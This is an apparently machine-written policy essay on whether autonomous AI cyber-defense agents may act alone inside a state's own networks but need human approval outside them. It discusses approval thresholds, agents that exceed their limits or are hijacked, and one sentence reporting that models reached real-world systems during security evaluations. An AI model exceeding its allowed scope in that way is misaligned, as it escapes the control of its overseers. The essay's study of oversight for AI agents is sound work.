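# Whether the boundary of a state's own networks is a coherent limit for autonomous cyber defense

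## What autonomous cyber defenders do and where the proposed line runs

An autonomous defensive agent is software that detects an intrusion into a computer network, chooses a response and carries it out without a human approving each step. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) plans to deploy such agents across government networks and critical infrastructure under the name Cyber Shield, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. The US cyber strategy of March 2026 commits the government to AI agents for "network defense and disruption", according to Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations*. A common proposal for limiting these agents, the own-network line, would let them act alone inside the state's own networks but require human approval outside them.

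The rule treats a network as a place with walls and a door. A network is actually a set of machines that exchange data, together with the equipment that carries it. Each connection to the internet has an address, a number that other machines use to send traffic to it. A household, an office or several hundred mobile customers can share one address, so an address does not identify a person. Much of what an organization calls its network now sits in a cloud, on computers that one company (the provider) owns, runs and rents to its customers (the tenants).

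Attackers also rent computers, and they hijack other people's. A botnet is a group of hijacked machines, often home routers or cameras, that one operator controls by sending orders from a command server. A hijacked router usually belongs to someone with no part in the attack. The attacker sends traffic through it so that the victim sees the router's address instead of the attacker's.

### How a defensive agent works

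Developers now commonly build these agents around a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and connect it to tools that let it act. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, models such an agent's work as a loop of eight stages: perception, retrieval, reasoning, planning, action selection, execution, observation and reflection.

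In defense, the loop starts from a stream of records of logins, programs starting, and connections opening and closing. Suppose an account logs in from a new country at three in the morning and begins to copy files. The agent takes in the alert (perception) and looks up information on the account, the sending address and known attack methods (retrieval). It judges whether this is a thief or an employee on a trip (reasoning), lays out a response (planning) and picks the first step (action selection). It carries out that step through a tool, in practice a credential that lets it give commands to the login system or the firewall, the filter between a network and the internet (execution). Then it reads the result (observation), checks its own conclusion (reflection) and repeats the loop, which can happen many times in a single incident.

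The judgment in the middle is hard to get right, partly because defenders get poor feedback. An attacker's software gets an immediate signal of success or failure. Defensive work often has no such signal, as Dave Chismon, an NCSC chief technology officer, argued in a blog post that Martin (2026) covered in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, whereas a defender's mistake can disrupt live systems. Chismon's examples are a software patch that takes down the staff's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks a business function. Either could cause the outage that the defender wanted to prevent, so he wants a human to weigh each action and be accountable for it.

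Shahriar and colleagues use four levels of autonomy. A Level 0 agent only recommends actions, and a Level 1 agent assists a human operator. A Level 2 agent runs parts of a task but stops for approval at critical points, and a Level 3 agent plans and acts from start to finish with little or no human involvement. The levels describe how much an agent may do alone, separately from how capable it is, so the same model can drive a Level 1 assistant and a Level 3 agent. In the work Shahriar and colleagues surveyed, few defensive agents ran end to end without approval, and those with any power to act mostly handled low-risk tasks such as sorting alerts.

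### The usual actions, in order of reach

The NCSC offers defenders a five-factor framework for judging the risk of automating a task. Martin lists the factors as reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Ranking a defensive agent's possible actions by reach alone gives a workable order.

| Action | What the agent does | Whose equipment it changes | Who else may feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
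| End a login session | Cancels the pass that keeps a user signed in | The defender's login system | One user, who must sign in again |
| Isolate a machine | Cuts a computer off from the rest of the network | The defender's computer | Everyone who depends on that computer |
| Block an address | Tells the firewall to drop traffic from that address | The defender's firewall | Everyone who shares the address |
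| Redirect traffic | Sends data bound for one machine to another, for example to a server that the defender watches | The defender's routers, or the records of an internet provider or domain registry | The senders, who may be anywhere |
| Delete malware on someone else's device | Sends a command that removes the hostile program | A stranger's router, camera or computer | The owner, whom nobody has asked |
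| Disable an attacker's server | Breaks into the command server or overloads it | A machine that usually belongs to a hosting company | The host, its other customers and the state where it stands |

Actions that reach outside the state's own networks are not always more harmful than those that stay inside. Isolating the server that holds a hospital's patient records could hurt far more people than removing a malicious program from a stranger's webcam, even though only the webcam is outside those networks. Blocking an address, in the third row, is hard to classify because the agent changes only its own firewall, but the people it shuts out are elsewhere.

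Most entries in the table fall under active cyber defense, meaning technical measures by or for a government to stop, weaken or trace a specific hostile operation, some of them on other people's machines. *UK Active Cyber Defence* (2019), a King's College London study, describes the British sense of the term as purely defensive, with no "hacking back", and contrasts it with more offensive readings elsewhere. Some governments are nevertheless adopting or considering the measures in the last two rows. The new US strategy refers to acting "proactively to disable cyber threats", and Germany is drafting a law that could widen the use of offensive cyber powers in peacetime, as RUSI's *Licence to Operate* notes.

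### Agents and attackers in late 2026

By then, attacking agents had become very capable. On December 1, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The test conditions somewhat favored the attacker, because the model ran with its safeguards off, no security team was responding, and a setup error gave it a head start. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular reported no successful attack on a fully hardened target in separate tests of that earlier model.

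Attacks outside the laboratory were cruder but already common. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September. The attackers' tools worked faster than people, searched exhaustively and cost little, but they exploited no new kinds of weakness and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. For now, therefore, what a defender does in the minutes after detection matters more than detection itself.

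Defensive agents lagged behind offensive ones. In the NCSC post *One does not simply defend agentically*, Chismon starts from the premise that defenders cannot use AI the way attackers can, and he calls safe autonomous action an unsolved problem. The Record lists fully autonomous fixing of vulnerabilities among the parts of Cyber Shield that do not yet exist. Shahriar and colleagues instead attribute the restraint of defensive agents to a deliberate preference for explainable, low-risk operation, not to a gap in capability. Both views can be true if "capability" means finding the right action most of the time and "safe" means almost never taking a disastrous one. The second standard is the one that matters to a government deciding whether to let an agent act alone. Defenders are also getting better models. In August, OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of its GPT-5.6 Sol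 model, as Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

The reason to let such agents act alone is speed. The NCSC warns that AI can already compress an attacker's reconnaissance and search for weaknesses from weeks into minutes, while an approval takes as long as a person needs to read, think and answer. If each approval took twenty minutes, one would use up about a fifteenth of the five-hour attack in the institute's test, which a defender could bear, but ten in a row would use up more than three hours. The harm from waiting therefore depends on how many steps need approval as well as on how fast the attacker moves, and a rule that exempts routine steps saves most of the time.

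The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a pilot in which teams at nine public bodies used frontier models for a month to search published government code for flaws. They identified 407, and the model use cost £13,000. One team used six AI stages, each challenging the one before, but a team member still checked every line before a finding went further. The participants concluded that agents produce candidate findings far faster than people can validate them. The resulting delay did little harm because no attack was under way, but an intruder already inside a network would use it to go deeper.

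Csernatoni and Pawlak (2026) argue more broadly in *When AI Agents Attack* that security frameworks built around human adversaries and identifiable operators will struggle with systems that work continuously and at scale. Requiring approval before each action is part of those older frameworks, since it rests on the assumption that the adversary also has to stop and think.

### The line and three tests of it

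The simplest version of the own-network line lets the agent act at once if the action would change a machine in the state's own networks. For any other machine, the agent may prepare the action but must wait for an authorized human to approve it. In terms of the levels above, the agent works at Level 3 on the state's own networks and at Level 2 everywhere else.

Existing plans address both sides of the proposed line. Cyber Shield's defensive "blue" agents would work under the control of the organizations that own the networks, and Computer Weekly describes them as able to act "without necessarily needing human intervention". A recommendation published in Just Security would require executive-level authorization and a documented risk assessment for high-risk offensive operations by very capable agents. Many cases fall between these two. Cyber Shield itself is meant for critical infrastructure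 as well as government departments, and an electricity company's network is the state's "own" only in a loose sense. A system might count as the state's own because of its location, who owns it, who controls it, or whether the state has permission to act on it, and these tests can give different answers.

A coherent line must pass three tests. It must be *determinate*, so that two competent officials with the same facts would put the same machine on the same side. It must be *relevant* to the risks it is meant to control. Approval exists to prevent harms such as damage to an uninvolved person's property, a breach of another state's sovereignty or unwanted retaliation, so those harms should mostly lie beyond the line. Finally, the line must be *applicable*, so that the agent can work out which side a machine is on with the information and time it has.

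A rule can meet some of these tests and fail others. A rule that let agents act alone on even-numbered addresses would be determinate, and a machine could apply it almost instantly, but it would have nothing to do with risk. A rule based on who legally owns a server might be determinate and relevant but still fail in use, because the answer is in a paper contract that the agent can't consult. The third test matters in practice. Martin noted that in the summer of 2026, models from four leading developers reached real-world systems during security evaluations.

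None of the tests requires a perfectly sharp line, and most useful distinctions don't have one. Nobody can say at which house a town ends, but the market square is clearly inside it, and a speed limit for towns still works. A line with a few borderline cases is vague, but the agent can easily handle them by treating any doubtful machine as outside and asking before acting. This becomes impractical when doubtful machines make up a large share of the daily work, because the agent is then asking constantly and the gain in speed is lost.

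Contradiction is a worse fault than vagueness. The own-network line would be contradictory if two reasonable readings of "own" gave firm but different answers about an ordinary case. More facts about the machine would not settle such a case, and somebody would have to choose between the readings. An objection to the line therefore has to show that these faults affect ordinary cases, not just odd ones, or that the line puts the serious risks on the wrong side.

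### An invented case: the ministry's email

In a hypothetical case, a ministry keeps its email in a foreign company's cloud, at the company's data center in the ministry's own country. The ministry holds the administrator's account for its mailboxes but cannot access the underlying hardware or software. Every night the service copies the mail to a backup in another country.

One night an attacker uses a stolen administrator's password to open a senior official's mailbox, copies its contents and starts deleting the backup. The connections come from 400 hijacked home routers. Ninety are in the ministry's own country, where their owners have noticed nothing, and the other 310 are in other countries. The attacker controls all of them through a command server rented under a false name from a hosting company in a third state.

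The ministry's agent detects the intrusion within a minute. It can end the attacker's session. It can also isolate the mail system, which would cut off the ministry's 4,000 staff, or block the 400 addresses, which would shut out any household using one of them that needs the ministry's website that night. An internet provider has given the agent a way to redirect the domestic routers' traffic away from the command server. The agent can also send a command that removes the malware from the routers, and it could shut down the command server by exploiting a flaw in it. The official who can approve actions outside the ministry's own networks will take twenty minutes to answer.

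## The case for free action inside and human approval outside

In *Fighting AI with AI*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Baldoni (2026) proposes a version of the own-network limit for AI defenders. An agent may have only moments to cut a connection, cancel a credential, isolate a machine or reroute traffic, so he wants governments to authorize limited categories of these actions in advance. Entering the infrastructure of an adversary or a third country would still need a government's authorization.

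Baldoni argues that if an AI agent exceeds its limits or an attacker hijacks it, the company hosting it may be able to stop it directly, which a government often cannot do. He would let such companies take "narrow and reversible measures" on systems they control, such as revoking access or suspending the agent, once events cross a threshold the government set beforehand. Public authorities would lead any further action. He finds the same division in an August 2026 White House memorandum on private surveillance of foreign criminal groups.

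Under this proposal, a system counts as inside if the defender controls it, whoever owns it. Even inside, an action must belong to a category that the government has approved. Baldoni calls the companies' measures "reversible" and the defensive agent's only "limited", but both words reflect the same caution. The simplest own-network rule, which allows any autonomous action inside, is more permissive than anything he defends.

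### Standing orders in US military doctrine

The US armed forces already divide their cyber defense in a similar way, though for human operators. The last public edition of their rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Cyberspace Operations* (2018), known as JP 3-12. The Pentagon revised it in December 2022 and restricted the new edition to holders of its access cards, according to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023). The U.S. Army War College's *Strategic Cyberspace Operations Primer* (2023), published a year after the revision, cites JP 3-12 and keeps its main categories, so the 2018 wording is probably still a fair guide.

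JP 3-12 separates internal defensive measures from response actions. In internal measures, operators hunt for intruders, reroute traffic, and isolate and restore compromised machines within the defended network. On the Defense Department's own network, a standing order covers this work, so a team can start as soon as it finds a breach. Response actions take place outside the defended network and "without the permission of the owner of the affected system". They require a separate military order and careful consideration of scope, rules of engagement and measurable objectives. The Joint Chiefs explain the difference by noting that internal defense is always necessary, while response actions are episodic. Some response actions could amount to a use of force.

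An action counts as a response action only if the machine is outside the defended network and its owner has not agreed. If a router's owner invites the military to clean it, the work is not a response action, even though the router is outside. The boundary can also move, because the defended network is whatever the forces have orders to defend. That could be a power company's network as well as the department's own.

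The line between internal and external action depends little on severity. Closing a router port that an intruder is using is an internal countermeasure. External countermeasures need the same coordination and legal review as any other response action, even though they are normally nondestructive, affect only the malicious activity and end when the threat stops. But effects on other people's networks do matter. The body that owns or operates a network may generally defend it unless doing so would compromise those networks, and a central headquarters coordinates defensive actions whose effects reach them.

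The Joint Chiefs also sort cyberspace by color. Blue covers the areas that the United States and its partners protect, and any others the department may be ordered to protect. Red covers whatever an adversary owns or controls, and gray is everything else. An adversary controls a machine only if it alone can direct the machine, so a hidden presence is not enough. A hijacked home router that still works for its owner would normally be gray, even while it is relaying an attack. The colors do not determine who may act, because the standing orders cover only the defense of the department's own network, which is a small part of blue.

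Supporters of drawing the line at a state's own networks can cite all this as a working precedent, but the precedent is for trained people, who can act under a standing order without asking a superior. JP 3-12 contains no argument for the further step of letting software act without an operator's approval.

### Herpig's wider inside

Herpig's *Active Cyber Defense* (2023) proposes nine norms for governments that conduct active cyber defense, one of which ranks the spaces where an operation can have effects. Its definitions of these spaces come from Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Active Cyber Defense Operations* (2021). Blue space is the government's whole jurisdiction, including private companies and households. Green space is the jurisdiction of allies, red space is that of the country where the attack originates, and gray space is everywhere else.

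Herpig argues that governments should try to reach their goals in blue space first, because they have full jurisdiction there, can use powers such as search and seizure, and can more easily limit risk and prevent escalation. In green space, they should work with the ally concerned. They can act in red space if they have solid technical attribution (evidence of who is behind the attack), respond in proportion and communicate clearly. Gray space should ideally come last, because it belongs to states not involved in the dispute. Any action outside blue space should need approval from "the highest echelons of government". He cites Australia, where the signals intelligence agency must ask the minister of defence for approval.

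Herpig's "inside" is thus a jurisdiction, which is far larger than a government's own networks. He wants a warrant before any intrusive measure, at home or abroad, with a prompt review afterwards if the danger is too urgent to wait for one. His norms support acting at home first and seeking higher-level approval to act abroad, but they don't support free action at home.

The difference between the three versions shows up in an ordinary case, the 90 hijacked domestic routers used against the ministry's email.

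| Version | What counts as inside | What the defender may do there | What action outside needs | The 90 domestic routers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baldoni | Systems the defender controls | Limited categories of action, authorized in advance | A government's authorization | Unclear: neither foreign nor under the ministry's control |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | The network that forces have orders to defend | Internal defensive measures, under a standing order on the department's own network | A separate military order, unless the owner agrees | Outside, unless forces have orders to defend them |
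| Herpig | The state's whole jurisdiction | Active cyber defense, with a warrant if intrusive | Approval at the highest level | Inside |

### What the line costs in speed

The line makes sense only if it doesn't delay the actions that matter most. Its supporters can argue that most useful work happens inside the state's own networks, where the agent can act without approval. According to the Joint Chiefs, most defensive missions consist of internal measures. In the ministry's case, the agent could end the attacker's session, isolate the mail system and block the 400 addresses before the official had read the first message. Only the router cleanup and the attack on the command server would clearly have to wait.

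Herpig adds that intrusive operations are usually expensive, one-off efforts that do not lastingly improve a country's security. They can also take months to prepare, according to Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, so a twenty-minute approval adds very little delay. That argument is weaker now, because models that can break into a hardened test network within hours could also shorten the preparation, which would make the wait for approval a larger share of the total time.

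### Authority, borders and a rule that others can recognize

The argument from authority begins with ownership. A ministry that runs a login system may end sessions on it without an outsider's agreement. A navy can maneuver in waters that belong to no state, but cyberspace, in the words of the U.S. Army War College, "is all owned by someone". Any action the agent takes outside the ministry's systems therefore affects property whose owner may object. An official's approval ensures that a person has considered the lack of the owner's permission and will answer for the decision, but it does not replace that permission.

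This argument depends on the boundary itself. If a router passes from a stranger to the ministry, the ministry gains the right to remove malware from it, although neither the device nor the command has changed. But the boundary is set by permission, and it matches the edge of a network only where the state runs everything inside and has no agreements with anyone outside. If an outside owner signs a contract allowing the ministry to remove malware from a machine, the ministry has authority to do so even though the machine is not on its network.

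The risk of an international dispute depends on the state's border, not the edge of its own networks. Deleting malware from the 90 domestic routers could anger their owners, but no foreign government would have cause to protest. Deleting it from the other 310 would mean acting in other states' territory. The argument therefore fits Herpig's blue space much better than the own-network line, which treats all 400 routers alike.

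The record so far suggests that careful operations carry modest risk. Herpig describes how Germany's federal criminal police used the Emotet malware's own access to remove it from infected computers around the world, probably tens of thousands of them by Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's account. No affected government complained publicly. He also cites the analyst James Lewis, who wrote in 2021 that two decades of malicious cyber activity had never led to escalation. But people planned the Emotet operation, and it benefited the owners of the machines, so it is weak evidence about an agent that picks its own foreign targets and could repeat one mistake on hundreds of machines before diplomats learn of it.

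Supporters also value the boundary because it can be stated briefly. In *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), Interface argues that existing norms are too ambiguous to guide operators, and counts roughly 300 pages of doctrine for someone planning a US Air Force cyber operation within NATO. It argues that clear thresholds help the acting state avoid overreach and help the affected state decide whether to respond.

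The own-network line would also help other governments assign responsibility. They can't see how an agent weighed the risks, but they can sometimes find out that it changed a machine on their territory. If the state keeps to the line, a person must have approved that change, so the state can't later blame the software. The line in effect commits the state to taking responsibility, which a rule such as "act proportionately" could not easily do.

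A recognizable rule needs a clear threshold, but that threshold need not be a place. Interface's own "red flags" mostly concern effects and conduct, such as causing injury or losing control of an operation. A place has the practical advantage that an agent can in principle establish where it is about to act, whereas it can only predict whether someone will get hurt. That advantage disappears if governments draw different boundaries. The versions in the table already treat a household router differently, so a foreign ministry that read only "own networks" would not know what the state had promised. Baldoni wants the United States and its European allies to adopt compatible protocols for containment and for deploying defensive agents, and any such protocol would have to define what counts as inside.

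### Knowledge and the ability to undo mistakes

A defender usually knows its own network better than anyone else's. In a brief for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, Persi Paoli and Dominioni (2024) find the strongest use of defensive AI inside the network and on its perimeter, where the defender has large amounts of data to train and improve its models. Attackers, by contrast, may lack data about the target before an intrusion. The AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models show that this disadvantage has shrunk since 2024, but the defender still has the login records and the network plan, and can phone the owner of a machine that behaves oddly.

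Acting inside the defended network also requires knowing less about the intruder. An agent can close a port that an intruder is using without knowing whether the intruder is a criminal, a foreign intelligence service or a student. The Joint Chiefs call attribution crucial for action outside the defended network that goes beyond basic self-defense. Attribution can require long analysis and help from other agencies, so an agent working within minutes will often not have it.

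Defenders usually know their own networks better than outside ones, but not always. Herpig wants thorough reconnaissance before any operation on an adversary's systems, and his examples, including the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program, show that outsiders can learn a foreign network in detail. The Joint Chiefs concede that planners often fail to consider which segments of the department's own network a commander relies on. An agent might well understand a botnet that analysts have tracked for a year better than a forgotten server on the ministry's own network. If knowledge is the reason for letting an agent act alone, the rule should depend on what the agent knows about the particular machine.

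The ministry's agent can also undo its changes more easily inside the ministry's network, because it still has the controls it used to make them. It can let a user sign in again, reconnect the mail system or delete a firewall rule. If its cleanup command crashes a router outside the network, it has probably lost its only connection to the device, and the owner will have to fix the damage. As an example of how this can happen, Stiftung Neue Verantwortung describes defenders who test their removal tool only on the latest version of the software, while the infected machines run older ones.

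But the boundary doesn't separate reversible actions from irreversible ones either. An internet provider that has redirected traffic away from a command server can restore the route in moments, whereas an agent that deletes the ministry's only copy of a file does permanent harm inside the network. In the invented case, the attacker is already deleting the backup, so mistakes inside are becoming harder to undo. Baldoni makes reversibility a separate condition, which he would not need to do if every action on a system the defender controls were reversible. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung likewise lists the type of effect and the space of the effect as separate criteria, and refuses to attach a fixed level of risk to either.

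### The hospital objection

An agent that acts only inside the state's own networks can still do serious harm. Suppose it isolates a public hospital's records server to stop an intruder. Doctors can no longer see allergies and test results, and a patient dies. The agent never left the state's networks, so it needed no approval. Baldoni's stricter version might not have helped, because isolation is on his list of fast measures and is technically reversible. An engineer could reconnect the server in a minute, but the patient would already have missed an hour of treatment.

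Defenders of the line can reply that the harm at least falls under one accountable government. The state that gave the agent its powers also runs the hospital. It can order an inquiry, obtain all the records, compensate the family and withdraw the agent's permissions the same day. The family can sue in its own courts, and voters can punish the minister who signed the standing order. If the agent had disabled a hospital abroad, the patient's family would have had no vote on the policy, and their government would have had to seek answers from a foreign state that had reasons to withhold them.

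Harm abroad does call for a different kind of decision, made by someone with the standing to answer to another country, but the reply does not show that harm at home needs no decision beforehand. Accountability comes only after the death that approval is meant to prevent. The reply also works only if the law already makes clear who is liable. Herpig calls for such laws, and without them a ministry, a hospital and a software supplier could each blame the others. Finally, a private hospital's patients have the same courts and government as a public hospital's, so the reply supports a limit at the national border at least as well as one around the state's own networks.

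Advance planning gives the line's supporters a better answer. A government can list the machines in its own hospitals whose loss would endanger patients, and require approval before an agent isolates any of them. The Joint Chiefs already expect planners to identify "key terrain", including systems on which critical assets depend, and to rank it for protection. A state can do this for its own systems because it can inspect them and question the people who use them, which it can rarely do for someone else's server abroad. But under a rule with such a list, the agent is no longer free to act everywhere inside the state's networks, and whether a human must approve an action depends on the likely harm as well as the location.

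## The case that networks have no boundary fit for this purpose

The list of protected hospital machines keeps the own-network line and adds exceptions to it. Other critics doubt that a usable line exists. Military strategists argue that a defense organized by borders gives the attacker the initiative. Security engineers stopped trusting the network perimeter years ago. An action taken entirely inside one network can also cause damage in another. The strategic and engineering arguments come from writing about human teams and office networks, so they need some adapting before they apply to an agent.

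### Constant contact and the initiative

In 2018, US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement, the approach of operating against adversaries continuously instead of holding forces back until an attack. The approach's main theorists are Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) explain that recognized borders on land, at sea and in the air keep states apart in peacetime, so hostile contact is occasional. Even in outer space, where no state is sovereign, national systems run without connecting to each other. Computer networks do connect, which leaves rivals in what Fischerkeller and Harknett call "constant contact". For example, a foreign intelligence service can try to break into a ministry's mail server at any time.

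Attackers can use that contact to accumulate gains, each too small to justify a war. *Persistent Engagement in Cyberspace Is a Strategic Imperative*, the three theorists' summary of their case in The National Interest, gives the example of North Korea, which used online theft to get around sanctions and fund its missile program. Software changes constantly, so weaknesses keep appearing and disappearing, and security depends on who finds and uses them first. A defender that stays inside its own networks leaves the initiative to the attacker. Nakasone concluded in *A Cyber Force for Persistent Operations*, written while he led Cyber Command, "If we are only defending in 'blue space,' we have failed."

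This conflicts with the military precedent for the line. The Joint Chiefs' doctrine treats response actions separately partly on the grounds that they are episodic, but Nakasone says "we cannot operate episodically". If operations abroad are as routine as operations at home, that reason for a separate order no longer holds. He also notes that the targets are mostly states of computers and data, which change constantly in normal use. An approval can therefore be out of date when it arrives. In the ministry's case, the attacker could switch to another rented command server during the official's twenty minutes.

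But the own-network line allows defenders to leave their own networks after a human decides they should, and persistent engagement has always involved such a decision. Nakasone distinguishes his forces' networks from the enemy's "virtual territory", and he wants operations to pursue "objectives set by national leaders". Some of these operations also had the network owner's consent. SecurityWeek reported that Cyber Command sent a team to Montenegro before the 2020 US election to work with the government there against Russia-linked hackers.

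The theory even contains a reason to keep people in charge of foreign operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett expect states to watch what each side does and so learn which operations their rivals will tolerate, a process they call tacit bargaining. They concede that the process is at an early stage and that uncertainty about particular operations could cause unintended escalation. If software rather than a government chooses an operation, a rival may draw the wrong lesson from it.

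The harder problem for the line's supporters is that leaders could keep up with changing targets only by approving a whole campaign instead of each step. An agent working under such an approval would itself choose many of the foreign machines it acted on, much as it does at home under a standing order. The line would then separate two kinds of advance permission, and its value would depend on how narrowly officials wrote the permission for foreign operations.

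The record of persistent engagement is mixed. Its theorists write in The National Interest that the escalation critics feared has not happened, and they credit the approach with disrupting Russian interference in two US elections. Goldman was more cautious in her chapter of *Ten Years In* (2020), edited by Schneider, Goldman and Warner, where she listed how persistence produces stability as one of several unanswered questions. After he retired, Nakasone told a conference that the United States was falling "increasingly behind" and was "unable to secure our networks", according to CyberScoop. Defense One (2026) still listed the Chinese-linked group Volt Typhoon, embedded in American critical infrastructure, as a current threat. Nobody can say how much worse things would have been without the foreign operations. Even with them, the country still had to find and evict intruders at home, which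 an agent limited to the state's own networks would be allowed to do without delay.

Interconnection does not abolish borders either. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes the internet as a set of "changing, overlapping and conflicting" territories and cites the disputes between Facebook and German courts. This description only partly supports the case for a network boundary, because overlapping territories mean that two authorities can claim the same machine.

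### Zero trust and the end of the perimeter

Companies used to guard a network at a single entrance, the firewall, and someone who got past it could reach most of what lay behind it. The Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs formed in 2004, argued that this arrangement was failing because employees worked from elsewhere, business partners needed access, and attacks came in with ordinary email and web traffic. The group called the change "de-perimeterization" and urged companies to build protection into each system and each piece of data.

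The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out a general design on these lines in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020). Its central rule is that an organization should not trust a user or device merely because of its physical or network location, or because the organization owns it. When an employee requests a file, a checkpoint holds the request while a program called the policy engine checks who is asking, what condition the device is in and whether the behavior looks normal. Any access granted lasts only for that session, and the organization encrypts traffic even between two machines in the same room. In the ministry's case, the stolen password alone would not have been enough if the engine had also checked the device and detected an administrator connecting through a stranger's home router.

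A critic of the boundary can argue that if engineers no longer treat "inside" as a sign of safety, governments shouldn't base a rule for autonomous agents on it. This objection is sound if the rule is applied in a way that lets an agent trust internal machines as well as act on them. An attacker who controls a machine inside the ministry could feed the agent false records and trick it into isolating healthy computers, while staying inside the area where the agent needs no approval. An agent that is free to act on internal machines therefore still has to doubt what they report.

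The wider inference confuses whether to believe a request, which zero trust addresses, with who has authority to change a machine, which determines the own-network line. An organization that checks every request, including those from inside, can still know which machines it may change. NIST's design relies on that knowledge, because it calls for the organization to monitor the security of its devices and compile a detailed inventory of them before it adopts zero trust. The organization can repair or erase only the devices it administers, even though its policy engine can refuse a request from any device.

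Without a network perimeter, a state can still define its boundary by what it has authority over, though not by network location. The critics are still partly right, because a boundary based on authority is a list of machines and permissions that changes whenever someone enrolls a laptop or signs a contract. Rented cloud systems complicate the list further, because the tenant and the provider each have authority over different parts of the same service. An agent could no longer take an internal address as proof that a machine is the state's own.

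### A substation and its neighbors

Even a perfect list of the state's machines would not show where the effects of changing them end. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) examines this problem through a deliberately simplified scenario in an electricity substation. A defensive agent watches network traffic and readings from the system that operators use to control the equipment. It detects what look like hostile commands to the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when a fault occurs.

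The agent's confidence and risk scores pass a preset level, and within milliseconds it cuts off the affected parts of the network, reroutes the control traffic, blocks suspicious outside addresses and sets up decoys. It may not alter the relays' logic or operate physical switches without a human. It changes only the utility's own equipment, so if that equipment counts as the state's own, the simplest version of the line permits all these changes.

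A power grid, however, connects many operators. Yazdinejad and colleagues warn that isolating the substation could disturb systems in a neighboring country, whose government might see the disturbance as hostile. They don't describe the physical chain of events, but one possibility is that the control room loses its readings from the substation, misjudges how much power is crossing the border, and leaves the neighboring operator to absorb the difference.

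The scenario is invented, but European grid operators have seen the effects of local decisions spread in this way. On November 4, 2006, the German operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line over the river Ems so that a cruise ship could pass underneath. The resulting overloads split the European grid into three parts and cut power to more than 15 million households, according to the final report of UCTE, then the grid operators' association. People had planned the switching in advance, and no cyberattack or AI agent was involved. Human approval may not prevent spillover if the person approving misjudges the effects.

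Yazdinejad and colleagues argue more broadly that machine-speed defense breaks four assumptions, one of which is that jurisdiction and responsibility are "territorially bounded". They also argue that international rules on cyber operations presuppose that a person intended an action and that others can attribute it to a state. But nobody directs an automatic response at the moment it happens, and a private company will often be running it. The harm could then fall outside both the state's responsibility and the company's liability.

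Effects do cross borders, but the argument about responsibility goes too far. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the standard reference, attribute the conduct of state organs to the state and contain no general requirement of intent. A ministry that installs an agent and sets its limits can't disown the result on the grounds that no official pressed a key. State responsibility is harder to establish when the agent belongs to a private utility, whose actions the law doesn't normally attribute to the state. An injured neighbor would have to argue that the government failed to take reasonable care to prevent the harm, and governments disagree about how far that obligation extends in cyberspace. But the neighbor would face the same difficulty if an engineer at the utility had isolated the substation by hand.

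The remedy in the same article keeps a boundary but gives it a smaller role. The agent must restrict itself and bring in a human if any one of four conditions holds:

*t* > *T*, or confidence < *τ*<sub>C</sub>, or risk > *τ*<sub>R</sub>, or externality > *τ*<sub>X</sub>

*t* is time, *T* is the time limit, and each *τ* is a threshold that operators and regulators set in advance. Confidence is the agent's certainty about the threat, risk is the likely damage, and externality is the likely effect on others. Triggers include any action that affects "external administrative domains" or involves connections shared between grids. Yazdinejad and colleagues also propose that operators notify their neighbors and agree with them beforehand on which automatic actions are acceptable.

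An agent can't apply the externality condition unless it knows where its own domain ends, so the proposal still needs a boundary. The difficulty is time, because the proposal starts from the premise that a human can't respond within milliseconds. If isolating the substation would cross the threshold, the agent must wait for approval or fall back on a "reduced-authority safe mode", and either might fail to stop the attack. Agreements with neighbors could settle the foreseeable cases in advance. In the remaining cases, the agent would need a way to estimate its effects on others, which the article doesn't provide.

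### The No-IP seizure

Microsoft's attempt to stop two families of malware in 2014 showed how far spillover can reach when many people share one piece of infrastructure. No-IP, an American company, ran a service for people whose internet address keeps changing. It gave each customer a permanent name, called a hostname, under one of its own domains, and recorded the address the name currently led to. Customers used these names to reach home cameras, small websites and office computers, while criminals used them to communicate with infected machines.

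Boscovich (2014) reported in *Microsoft takes on global cybercrime epidemic in tenth malware disruption* that Microsoft had detected the two malware families more than 7.4 million times in a year. He wrote that No-IP accounted for 93 percent of the two families' use of such naming services. Researchers at the security firm Kaspersky wrote in Securelist that cybercriminals had long favored these services. Microsoft asked a federal court in Nevada for control of 23 No-IP domains, without notifying the company, and the court agreed on June 26. Microsoft was to intercept traffic for the malicious hostnames and pass everything else on.

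On June 30 Microsoft took over the domains, and legitimate customers began losing service. No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) attributes the outage to misconfigured Microsoft servers that could not answer the usual billions of queries a day. Microsoft acknowledged an unspecified "technical error". It returned 22 of the domains on July 2 and the last on July 3. When the companies settled a week later, Microsoft accepted that No-IP had not knowingly been involved with the malware.

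Krebs on Security (2014) published the first estimates of the damage, and No-IP (2014) later issued a higher total in a press release. All the large estimates come from No-IP, which was in a legal dispute with Microsoft and had a reason to emphasize them.

| What was counted | Figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Hostnames accused of serving malware | More than 18,400 | Microsoft to the court, according to Krebs on Security |
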